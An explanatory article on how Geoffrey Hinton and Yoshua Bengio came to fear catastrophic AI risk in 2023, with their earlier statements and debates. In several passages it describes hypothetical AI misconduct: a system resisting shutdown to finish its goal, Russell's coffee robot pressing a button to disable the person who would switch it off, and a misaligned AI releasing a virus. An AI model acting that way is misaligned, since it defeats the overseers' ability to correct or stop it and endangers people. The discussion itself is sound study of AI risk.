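# Senior machine learning researchers who came to fear catastrophic AI risk in 2023

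## Who changed their minds in 2023, and about what?

In 2023 several of the scientists who built modern artificial intelligence (AI) said publicly that they had been wrong about its dangers. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto and, until that spring, Google, and Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal. Both had long believed that machines as clever as people were far off, but in the first half of 2023 they came to think that such machines might arrive within five to twenty years and that nobody yet knew how to control them. Yann LeCun, their friend and long-time collaborator, saw the same evidence but called the idea of a superintelligent AI escaping human control "preposterously ridiculous", Digital Trends reported.

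In this debate, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. Existential risk is the risk of the most extreme catastrophes, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.

### The three laureates

In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery gave Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the 2018 Turing Award, a $1 million prize that computer scientists often compare to the Nobel (ACM 2019). It honoured their work on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all of today's AI. In 1986 Hinton helped show how these networks could learn their own internal representations of data. LeCun developed the type of network that became standard for recognising images. Bengio found a way to represent the meanings of words as long lists of numbers, and his group later introduced a form of "attention", the mechanism today's chatbots rely on to weigh some parts of a text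 more heavily than others.

For much of that time, their field thought they were wasting their efforts. In the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*, Hinton recalled that almost everyone else in computer science had abandoned neural networks. That changed in 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the ImageNet image-recognition contest and nearly halved the next-best error rate. Sutskever later became chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT, one of the systems that alarmed Hinton.

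People listened largely because of this history. Hinton and Bengio had understood the technology better than their critics once before, and by 2023 they were the two most cited computer scientists in the world, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Most of their profession had ignored the subject. Bengio guessed, in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, that perhaps 0.1% of machine learning researchers used to pay attention to existential risk, and maybe 5% by the autumn of 2023. Hinton's Nobel Prize in Physics, which the University of Toronto lists beside his Turing Award, came in 2024, too late to affect how his first warnings were received.

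### How the systems work, and how they might do harm

A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights store what the network has learned. To teach a network to recognise cats, researchers show it photographs with the right answers attached. An algorithm compares the network's answer with the right one, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many photographs, the network can label new ones. The result is an enormous collection of numbers, and it is hard to tell from them why the network answers as it does.

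A large language model applies the same procedure to text. It is trained to predict the next word of a document, using a large part of what people have put on the internet. In its announcement of GPT-4, the successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT, OpenAI describes a second stage in which human ratings steer the model towards helpful and inoffensive answers, but attributes most of the model's abilities to the first stage. Those abilities had grown quickly. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI's engineers had accurately forecast one measure of GPT-4's prediction error from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power, but they admitted that some specific skills remained hard to predict, so even experts who understood the method could be surprised by the results.

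Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do about every thinking task a person can. A superintelligence is much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Neither existed in 2023, and OpenAI (2022) had warned when it released ChatGPT that the chatbot sometimes gave plausible-sounding answers that were wrong or nonsensical.

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) explained to the United States Senate, in largely non-technical terms, how such systems might cause a disaster. The simplest case is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Replacing a harmless instruction with a malicious one takes little skill, and Bengio noted that non-experts had already gotten GPT-4 to give advice on designing dangerous pathogens.

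Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend, and it can arise without anyone intending harm. Bengio compared it to a problem with contracts. No contract can list every circumstance, so a supplier can follow the wording and still defeat the purpose. Anyone who writes down a goal for an AI system has the same difficulty. In his May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio imagined an AI that is asked to fix climate change and responds with a virus that wipes out much of the human population, because the instructions had not made clear enough what counted as harm.

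Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Bengio thinks this could happen because a system that has been switched off cannot finish its task. Staying on is therefore useful for almost any goal, and a sufficiently capable system could work to prevent a shutdown even if nobody programmed it to value survival. Misuse can also cause loss of control, if someone deliberately builds an AI to pursue its own survival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a "passive" form, in which people hand over so many decisions that human control weakens without any AI system resisting. Bengio told Obsolete that he preferred the term "loss of control" to "existential risk" because people might lose control of an AI and suffer for it without dying out.

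### The year in dates

The public argument began with ChatGPT's release and took about a year. The systems that changed these scientists' minds are now old. LIMSWiki's *ChatGPT* records that the product ran on GPT-6 Astra by September 2026.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, which Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the same day.
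- 22 March: date of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter for a six-month halt to training systems beyond GPT-4.
- 29 March: Bengio co-signed that letter, by the account of his institute in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.
- 1 May: Hinton announced that he had left Google.
- 22 May: Bengio published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*.
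- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, with Hinton and Bengio among the signatories.
- 15 June: Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported LeCun's dismissal of the threat.
- 24 June: Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, answered the usual objections one by one.
- 25 July: Bengio testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee.
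- 12 August: Bengio (2023), in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, described his change of mind.
- October: Hinton and Bengio led the author list of a position paper on AI risks.
- 1–2 November: Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

### What counts as a conversion

Journalists are quick to report a change of heart, and their reports can be imprecise. On 31 May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. In the August essay, Bengio denied having said this and explained at length what he had been trying to say. Anyone drawing conclusions from who changed sides needs something stricter than a headline.

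A conversion, then, is a documented public change from dismissing or postponing catastrophic AI risk to treating it as serious and near enough to act on. A case has to pass three tests:

1. There is an earlier statement on record in which the person dismissed or postponed the risk.
2. There is a later public statement that contradicts it.
3. The person has given their own account of the change.

Identifying a convert requires an earlier statement that conflicts with the later one, and Stuart Russell is the clearest example of why. Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but he had already warned about losing control of superhuman AI in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He should therefore not be counted as a convert, and neither should many others who signed that year's open letters.

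The contradiction must also concern catastrophe, since general worry about AI is not enough. Bengio had spent years speaking against algorithmic discrimination and autonomous weapons, and he helped produce a declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018. Yet he later wrote that he had believed during this time that existential concerns would matter only in a distant future. A researcher who starts calling for chatbot regulation may likewise not have changed their mind about catastrophe.

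The person's own account matters because colleagues are unreliable sources for each other's views. Bengio told the Senate that LeCun, like Hinton and himself, now expected human-level AI within "a few years to a couple of decades". He may be right, but this is his description of LeCun's view, not LeCun's own statement. First-person accounts also have weaknesses, since people remember events as neater than they were, and Bengio wrote that cognitive biases were probably still affecting his thinking.

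Bengio's statements of 2023 easily satisfy the last two tests. His FAQ includes the objection that nobody could have written safety rules for aeroplanes before the Wright brothers flew, so it is a waste of time to guard against superhuman AI before anyone knows what it will look like. "I used to think exactly like this", he replied, and said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his estimate. Hinton was as direct in an interview quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He said he had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and "Obviously, I no longer think that." However, both men were recalling their earlier views in 2023, which is weaker evidence than a dismissal printed at the time, as the first test requires.

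### Capability, timeline and danger

"Changing one's mind about AI" can mean revising one's beliefs about any of three things: what present systems can do and what they still lack, when human-level AI or superintelligence will arrive, and how likely such a system would be to cause a catastrophe once it existed. These beliefs influence one another, but a person can revise one without revising the others.

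In May 2023, Hinton was fairly measured in public about AI's capabilities. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that GPT-4 "eclipses a person" in general knowledge but reasoned less well than people do, and that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than humans as far as he could tell. His timeline had moved much further, to a tentative 5 to 20 years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

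Set side by side, the three laureates' positions in mid-2023 do not divide as neatly as the headlines suggested.

| | Capability | Timeline for human-level AI or beyond | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | The necessary ingredients are probably known already | 5 to 20 years | Grave; nobody knows how to control such systems |
| Bengio | Intuition mostly solved, parts of reasoning still missing | 5 to 20 years | Grave, for the same reason |
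| LeCun | Intuition mostly solved, parts of reasoning still missing | "Years if not decades", in Digital Trends' paraphrase | AI will not escape human control |

The capability column, which comes from Bengio's Senate testimony, puts him with LeCun and against Hinton, but on danger he sides with Hinton. Bengio and LeCun's disagreement therefore cannot have been mainly about how good ChatGPT was. If Bengio reported LeCun correctly, it was not chiefly about dates either. LeCun accepted that machines would one day surpass people. In remarks that AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* set beside Hinton's, he rejected the idea that being smarter than humans would lead machines to dominate them.

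Bengio's estimates are rough. He gave his old range as 20 to 100 years in the June FAQ and as "decades to centuries" in the August essay. His new range was 5 to 20 years in both, but he attached 95% confidence to it in June and 90% in August. These figures are personal judgements, so the difference means little.

Bengio's FAQ also contains a small piece of arithmetic that shows how the beliefs combine. He asked readers to put a probability on four statements, all on the assumption that regulation stays much as it is:

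- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if A is true, someone will deliberately give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if achieved.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

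The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)].

The term in the first square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. A is the timeline belief, and B, C and D together make up the danger belief. Capability has no separate term but affects A, as evidence about how much remains to be done.

In an invented example, a researcher puts A at 10%, B and C at 50% each, and D at 80%. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 1.5%. If the researcher raises A to 50% after ChatGPT appears, the risk becomes 7.5%, five times as high, although their opinion of how dangerous superhuman AI would be has not changed. Much of Bengio's change was of this kind. He had read Russell's book before its publication in 2019 and accepted its argument about misalignment intellectually, but the problem seemed far off. He told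 Obsolete that it was a matter of "one plus one equals two" once his timeline shortened.

The formula also describes someone who shortens their timeline and stays calm. With A at 50%, the total stays small only if the other terms keep it down. B is hard to set very low, because it takes only one person among billions with the means and the wish. Most of the reassurance then has to come from D. If the same researcher raises D from 80% to 99%, the risk falls from 7.5% to under 0.4%, even though human-level AI is no further away.

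## What had Hinton and Bengio said about AI risk before 2023?

Both men dismissed the danger in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the futurist Martin Ford's book of interviews with 23 prominent figures in AI. Hinton told Ford that people should worry about nuclear war and engineered viruses, "not ultra-intelligent systems". Bengio said that the warnings of a runaway superintelligence were "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". These were considered remarks, because Ford's interviewees could revise and expand their transcripts before publication.

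Still, the two interviews give an incomplete picture of what either man thought. In 2015, Hinton had spoken much more pessimistically about controlling AI, and in 2017 Bengio's institute had accepted a large grant for AI safety research.

### The 2015 open letter

Hinton and Bengio both signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), as did LeCun. The institute's web page is now dated October, but CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced the letter on 11 January. By May, the blogger Korbonits (2015) had listed all three men among the signatories in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"*.

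The signatures prove very little about what they feared. The letter calls for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. Its signers included Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made the case for existential risk the year before, and Oren Etzioni, a researcher who had described the fear of machine intelligence as a "Frankenstein complex". Early that year, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) presented Bengio as one of the experts who were not worried about superintelligence, though its reporter added that he had not ruled out danger in the future. Bengio apparently signed the letter while thinking that catastrophe was remote.

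### Hinton's dates and his doubts about control

In mid-career, Hinton thought his research programme might succeed a century later, after his death, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*. The success of neural networks after 2012 made him more hopeful, at least about parts of the problem. In May 2015, The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* reported his prediction that computers would have "common sense" within a decade. He based this on "thought vectors", sequences of numbers that encode thoughts, and The Guardian reported that he saw a plausible path from them to something close to human reasoning.

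Hinton gave a very different impression at a conference at the Royal Society in London. The journalist Khatchadourian (2015) heard him talking to Bostrom there and reported the conversation in *The Doomsday Invention*. Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a force for good. Hinton replied that political systems would use it to terrorise people, and that he believed agencies such as America's National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom then asked why he did the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

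Hinton's prediction of common sense by 2025 is hard to reconcile with his prediction of no AI before 2070. He may have regarded common sense as only one part of intelligence, or he may not have been firm about the dates. Either way, he was not sceptical about progress in general.

A little later, Khatchadourian asked Hinton whether anyone could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. A baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, he said, but less intelligent things do not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. This is the core of the argument about loss of control, and Hinton accepted it eight years before he left Google. He could accept it calmly because he expected no AI for 55 years, which brings the risk close to zero in Bengio's formula.

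By 2018 he was less definite about dates. He told Ford that it would be "quite a long time" before large neural networks could reason as well as people, and that AI would develop unevenly. He expected it to become much better than people at interpreting medical images but to remain much worse at reasoning about them. In 2016 he had forecast that it would soon outdo radiologists. He did not expect a single general-purpose machine like Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*.

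Ford then asked Hinton when a machine might pass a Turing test, in which it has to converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person, lasting two hours instead of five minutes. Hinton saw a reasonable probability that this would happen in "somewhere between 10 and 100 years", but a very small probability that it would happen before the end of the next decade. He also thought it quite likely that something else would wipe out humanity within the century. He named two existential threats "much bigger than AI". One was global nuclear war, and the other was a disgruntled graduate student making a virus that is highly contagious, highly lethal and slow to show symptoms.

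Counted from 2018, Hinton's range ran from 2028 to 2118. The 5 to 20 years he gave in 2023 ran from 2028 to 2043, so the earliest date stayed the same and the latest moved 75 years closer. The comparison is rough, since passing a long Turing test is not the same as outthinking people in general. But it suggests that Hinton had never ruled out an early arrival, and that in 2023 he stopped thinking a late one likely. He later recalled that he used to think such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more. That is a fair summary of his statements in 2015 and 2018, though it is more precise than they were.

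In the 2018 interview, Hinton also described two ideas that he would later build on. He told Ford that a person's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between neurons, and that "there's no way that you can give me your connection strengths". They would be useless to anyone else anyway, because no two brains have the same wiring. People therefore have to teach by example, showing each other how they respond to things. He also argued that very advanced AI would consist of communities of systems, because a community can take in far more data than a single system.

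In 2018 Hinton did not yet combine these ideas into the argument he would make in 2023, that digital intelligence has an advantage over biological intelligence. When Ford asked how the communities would work, Hinton said it was "the same with people": some members work things out from raw data, then give the others experiences that bring them to the same understanding. He did not add that identical digital networks, unlike brains, can copy each other's weights.

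Hinton's other worries in 2018 were about how people would use AI. He wanted countries to treat weapons that kill without human involvement as they treat chemical weapons, and he worried about voters being manipulated. He favoured "lots of regulation", though he admitted he was no expert on it. By November 2020, according to the headline of Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*, he was predicting, without any warning, that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) was "going to be able to do everything".

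Hinton therefore reversed his views on when such AI would arrive and how it ranked against other threats to humanity. He had always been pessimistic about whether people could control something smarter than themselves.

### What other experts expected in 2018

Hinton's dates were ordinary for the time. Ford asked everyone he interviewed for the year by which human-level AI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Eighteen answered, all but two of them anonymously, and five declined. The average answer was 2099, and the middle two were 2088 and 2098. The two named answers were 2029, from Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who was then at Google, and 2200, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

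Only four of the 18 answers (2029, 2036, 2038 and 2040) fall before 2068. The other 14 are later than the whole range Hinton and Bengio gave in 2023. A senior researcher who treated human-level AI as a problem for later generations was not unusual.

Ford called the survey "very informal", and he had chosen his interviewees for their prominence. Several of them doubted that deep learning alone would be enough. Ford pointed out that larger surveys mostly gave dates between 2040 and 2050, and Khatchadourian reported that Bostrom's poll of AI researchers had a median of 2050. But even 2050 was far enough away that few people thought they had to change their own work.

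### Bengio before 2018

Bengio was at first the more dismissive of the two. In a January 2016 interview, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight (2016) asked him about the idea that an AI might begin to improve itself and become difficult to control. "It's not how AI is built these days," Bengio answered. He said machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and only in specialised ways, and were still so stupid that he used to think the field should be called artificial stupidity. He agreed that people "ought to be talking about" the consequences of AI, but he worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over.

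Bengio's answer about self-improvement covers only the methods of 2016, while the people who worried about superintelligence were mostly worried about later methods. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where many of them gathered, complained in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (2016) that Bengio had dealt thoroughly with imminent extinction but passed over the possibility of extinction later on. In the same discussion, David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, wrote that he had spoken with Bengio about the issue several times and that "he has moved on this issue".

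Bengio began to give AI safety more thought after a January 2017 conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California, which produced the 23 Asilomar principles. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), he agreed that he had thought less about AI safety beforehand. He said that the discussions of safe AI had left "a strong impression" on him and that he found Stuart Russell's proposals inspiring. He signed the principles with some reservations. One of them called for highly autonomous systems whose goals "can be assured to align with human values", and Bengio thought "assured" was too strong, because perfect alignment might be impossible. He would have preferred a promise to do one's best. He might have found this doubt alarming if he had also expected superhuman AI within a few years, but he did not expect that.

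Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes a July 2017 grant of $2.4 million over four years for technical research on risks from advanced AI. Bengio and his colleagues at the University of Montreal received $1.6 million, and two professors at McGill University received the rest. Bengio had told the foundation that he could make good use of $400,000 a year, and it gave him the full amount. Its staff found "significant overlap" between his perspective on AI safety and their own, although some of their technical advisers had reservations about his research plan.

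A commenter on the forum post *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research* (2017) recalled meeting Bengio at a conference three years earlier and finding him "pretty dismissive of the whole issue". The commenter called the grant "a pretty large change of mind for him" and credited that year's conference. The comment came six years before the change of mind that made headlines. It is only a stranger's anecdote, but it fits what Bengio told Conn.

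### "Science fiction"

Bengio's interview with Ford a year later is therefore surprising. Ford asked whether people should worry about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings of a superintelligent AI that keeps improving itself. "I'm not concerned about these things," Bengio said, though he thought it fine that some people studied the question. As he understood the science, such scenarios were "not realistic" and were incompatible with how researchers built AI. He also thought these fears might be distracting from problems governments could act on immediately, such as killer robots, political advertising and biased data.

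Bengio limited his dismissal to the near term, adding in the same answer, "Things may be different in a few decades, I have no idea." He refused to guess when human-level AI would arrive, because "we have no clue", and said only that it would not be in the next few years. Borrowing an image from LeCun, he compared researchers to people climbing a hill who, as they near the top, see more hills behind it and cannot tell how many there are. One of those hills was what psychologists call System 2, or slow, deliberate reasoning. He hoped to build it from the same components that had worked for perception.

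Bengio also had some reason to distrust his own estimates of how fast AI would progress. He told Ford that his group's results in getting a computer to caption images had amazed him in 2014, and that a year earlier he would have said it could not be done within a year.

Bengio's public campaigning in this period was about other dangers. He had signed an open letter on autonomous weapons by early 2017. He later signed another to KAIST, a South Korean university that seemed to be moving towards research on killer robots. He told Ford that the university had since promised to avoid military systems without "a human in the loop". He also started the discussions that led to the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI, and from 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an international body.

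This work arose from a different concern than Bengio's warnings in 2023. He opposed killer robots and automated judges because the machines understood too little. He told Ford that they had no moral sense and "absolutely zero clues" about human context. In 2023 he feared machines that would understand too much for people to control. The two concerns lead to some of the same policies, but the first does not imply the second, and in 2018 Bengio held only the first.

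It is less clear why Bengio took money for safety research in 2017 but talked of AI risk as science fiction in 2018. Most likely, he found aligning AI with human values an interesting technical problem and did not expect a disaster if it went unsolved for a while.

### The 2019 debate with LeCun and Russell

In 2019 he sounded different again. That year LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article in *Scientific American* arguing that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves the long argument that followed on Facebook. "Instrumental convergence" is the technical name for the argument, which Bengio used in his later warnings, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on.

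Russell used the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee to show why a machine might stop a person from switching it off, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving or dominating. The coffee is worth 1, and there is a probability p that a person will switch the robot off before it gets there. The robot also has a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 1 − p if it doesn't press the button and 1 if it does, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero.

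Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate. In the example, this means adding a penalty c for pressing the button, so the robot presses it only if p is greater than c. LeCun objected to the reward. He wrote that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine such an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that if one machine did go wrong, people could build another to stop it. Russell replied that designers give machines the wrong objectives all the time, citing the software that social media companies use to maximise clicks.

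Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point, then mediated by summarising each side for the other. He thought it reasonable to expect a solution to misalignment, but said "it's not clear we can for sure". He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not, given what was at stake.

As the discussion went on, Bengio leaned towards Russell's view. He thought that an AI able to foil human attempts to give it harmless goals was probably not near, but found it hard "to completely deny that possibility". He worried that one greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous AI even if the technical problem had a solution. He added that as systems gain power, mistakes do more damage, eventually threatening all of society, and leave less time to react. When LeCun proposed that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems,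 Bengio answered that in existing methods where one network evaluates another, the evaluating network tends to be biased. He praised Russell's idea of building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore avoid actions that might hurt them. He wrote that it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues".

Bengio still distanced himself from the "terminator scenarios" in the media, and he did not call for anyone to slow down. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* often agrees with Russell and Bengio, but suggests that people had not significantly changed their minds. But Bengio's comments contain most of the argument he would make in 2023, including misuse by a single person, misalignment and the lack of warning, though not a short timeline.

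Bengio's change of mind therefore looks larger or smaller depending on which earlier statement it is compared with. In the 2018 interview with Ford, he dismissed as unrealistic a risk that he later treated as urgent, which makes the change a reversal. The Facebook debate suggests that mostly his sense of urgency changed. The interview meets the test of an earlier dismissal on record, but quoting it alone exaggerates how much his views changed in the spring of 2023.

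### How well did Bengio remember it?

Bengio described these years in an August 2023 essay, and parts of his account closely match the record. He remembered thinking it was good that some people studied AI safety while he did other research, which is almost what he told Ford. He also remembered assuming that human-level AI would be so different from existing systems that it was hard to design safety measures for it. This fits his habit of answering questions about future AI by describing current methods.

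The dates fit less well. The essay gives his old estimate as "decades to centuries", but when Ford asked him for a number in 2018, he declined to give one. The estimate may fairly reflect his view at the time, but he supplied it afterwards, and the size of his change in timeline depends on it.

He also remembered his former attitude as milder than it had been in 2018. In the essay, he recalled considering existential concerns distant but "worthy of attention", whereas he had complained to Ford that such fears took attention away from more pressing matters. Timing may partly explain the difference, because this passage describes his thinking around the time he read a preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible*, which came out in 2019. His comments in the Facebook debate that year do sound like the milder attitude he remembered.

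The essay credits Russell's book with increasing Bengio's awareness of existential risk. It leaves out the 2017 conference, where he heard Russell present his proposals two years before the book appeared, and the grant that had funded him to work on such problems since 2017. Bengio had therefore known the argument for longer than the essay suggests. This supports his own explanation that he had not absorbed what the danger meant for his career and was "somehow looking the other way".

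Near the end of the essay, he criticised people who ridicule others' views as science fiction, and pointed out that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction too. He did not mention that he had used the term "science fiction" about superintelligence five years earlier.

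## Why did Hinton change his mind?

Hinton came to believe that digital computers can learn better than brains, after assuming the opposite for about 50 years. "I suddenly decided I was wrong," he said in Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*. The chatbots of the time impressed him, but he later said that he spoke out because digital networks can share knowledge much more easily than people can. He had told Ford in 2018 that people cannot give each other their connection strengths, and by 2023 he was worried about the consequences of digital networks being able to do so.

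### Leaving Google

Hinton was alarmed before he left Google, where he had worked since it bought his three-person company for $44 million in 2013. When CBS News asked him in March 2023 how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine. Lazarus reported in *The godfather of AI* (2023) that by early May Hinton had been unable to sleep for months.

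The New York Times broke the news of Hinton's departure from Google on 1 May 2023. In *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, Metz (2023) reported that Hinton had given notice in April and had spoken by phone on 27 April with Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Hinton would not say what they had discussed.

Metz also wrote that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. Hinton objected on Twitter the same day. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* quotes him as writing that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He said he had actually left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. DW reported his further comment that Google "has acted very responsibly".

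Hinton was not a whistleblower, and his resignation is not evidence that Google had done anything wrong, but he did feel that his job restricted him. He said he could not discuss AI safety without thinking of Google's business "as long as I'm paid by Google", in an interview quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*. He also had good things to say about the company, and thought people would find them more credible once he had left. Two days after the Times interview, Hinton, who was 75, told a conference that he had also left partly because of his age, according to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

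Hinton had not signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, because he was reluctant to speak out while at Google and thought the proposal was unrealistic. He later told The New Yorker that China would not stop for six months.

Reports differ on whether Hinton regrets his part in developing AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. In November, The New Yorker reported that he had no regrets, and that he had answered one journalist's question about regret with a link to Edith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien".

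### Mortal computation

Hinton's change of mind began with his attempt, in his last few years at Google, to build AI that worked more like a brain and needed far less electricity. Training and running large networks plainly takes a great deal of power. A human brain runs on about 12 watts, while Toronto Life cites an estimate that ChatGPT used a gigawatt-hour a day in 2023. That is an average of 42 megawatts, or as much as 3.5 million brains, though the comparison is not quite fair because ChatGPT had some 100 million users.

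Hinton started from the fact that ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware. Manufacturers make every chip of a given type behave identically, so a trained network's weights will work the same way on any of them. This is convenient, but it requires high power and very precise manufacturing, as Hinton explained in the abstract of his Cambridge lecture of 25 May 2023 (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023).

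Hinton proposed to give up the separation of software from hardware. In an analogue chip, a weight can be the conductance of a tiny component, or how easily current flows through it, instead of a stored number. If the incoming signal is a voltage, the current equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance, so the chip multiplies the signal by the weight just by letting current flow. But no two analogue chips are exactly alike, so each would have to learn to use its own quirks, and its weights would be useless in any other chip. "They would have to go to school," Hinton told The New Yorker, but each would use about thirty watts instead of a megawatt.

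When such a chip broke, everything it had learned would be lost, so Hinton called the approach "mortal computation". *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), which builds on his work, describes the same tradeoff, in which nobody can copy such a program to millions of machines but the energy savings could be substantial.

Mortal computation also requires a different way of learning. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, works backwards through the layers from the error in the answer. It needs an accurate model of every calculation along the way, which doesn't exist for a chip full of unknown quirks. At the end of 2022 Hinton presented a paper on an alternative, the Forward-Forward algorithm. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) summarises the method and its motive, the lack of convincing evidence from neuroscience that the brain sends errors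 backwards in this way.

The algorithm runs the network forwards twice, once on real ("positive") data and once on false ("negative") data. For recognising handwritten digits, a positive example might be a picture of a 7 with the label "7", and a negative example the same picture with the label "3". Each layer has a score that Hinton calls its goodness, which is the sum of the squares of its units' outputs:

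G = y₁² + y₂² + … + yₙ²

A layer with three units whose outputs are 1, 2 and 0 has a goodness of 1 + 4 + 0 = 5. Each layer adjusts its own weights to raise its goodness for positive data and lower it for negative data. It can do this without information sent back from the layers above.

The results disappointed Hinton. Toronto Life reports that as his AI became more like a brain, it used less power but also performed worse. It also shared knowledge slowly, because it had to teach other machines much as a teacher instructs a student. Meanwhile, the power-hungry digital networks he had hoped to improve on were getting better quickly. Hinton now doubted his assumption that making AI more like the brain would make it more capable.

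Hinton's experiments showed that the brain-like methods he tried were inferior to backpropagation. They could not show on their own that digital computers learn better than brains, because the brain may use a much better method that nobody has discovered. Hinton allows for this in his lecture abstract, where he says only that backpropagation scales better than any procedure "yet found" for analogue hardware. But this gap in knowledge mattered less than it had before, because digital networks might become highly intelligent without anyone working out how the brain learns.

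### Jokes and a hundredth of the connections

For years Hinton had told people that it would be a long time before AI could explain why a joke was funny. Then PaLM, a Google language model, explained one to him. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* presents this as one of the moments that changed his mind.

He had a similar experience with ChatGPT. Fox News had asked him for an interview, and while trying out rude one-line replies he wrote "Fox News is an oxy moron". According to The New Yorker, he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It said the line implied that Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it said the line also implied that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished. He had only just made up the joke, so ChatGPT could hardly have copied an explanation of it from the internet.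 But ChatGPT found the cleverer half of the joke only after a hint, and a few jokes are a small sample.

Hinton accepted sceptics' description of such systems as glorified autocomplete but thought it proved less than they supposed. He told The New Yorker that to predict the next word really well, "you have to understand what's being said", so in his view training a network to predict well forces it to understand. This is a reasonable argument about what very good prediction would require, but it does not settle how much the models of 2023 understood, since a network can predict many words from shallow patterns.

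Another common complaint was that chatbots make things up. Hinton thought people do much the same when they remember. His example was John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, who testified about Watergate without knowing there were tapes of the conversations he described. Dean got many details wrong, including who had said what, but was right about the gist. Hinton called this confabulation and took it as a sign that the chatbots' memory worked somewhat like a person's.

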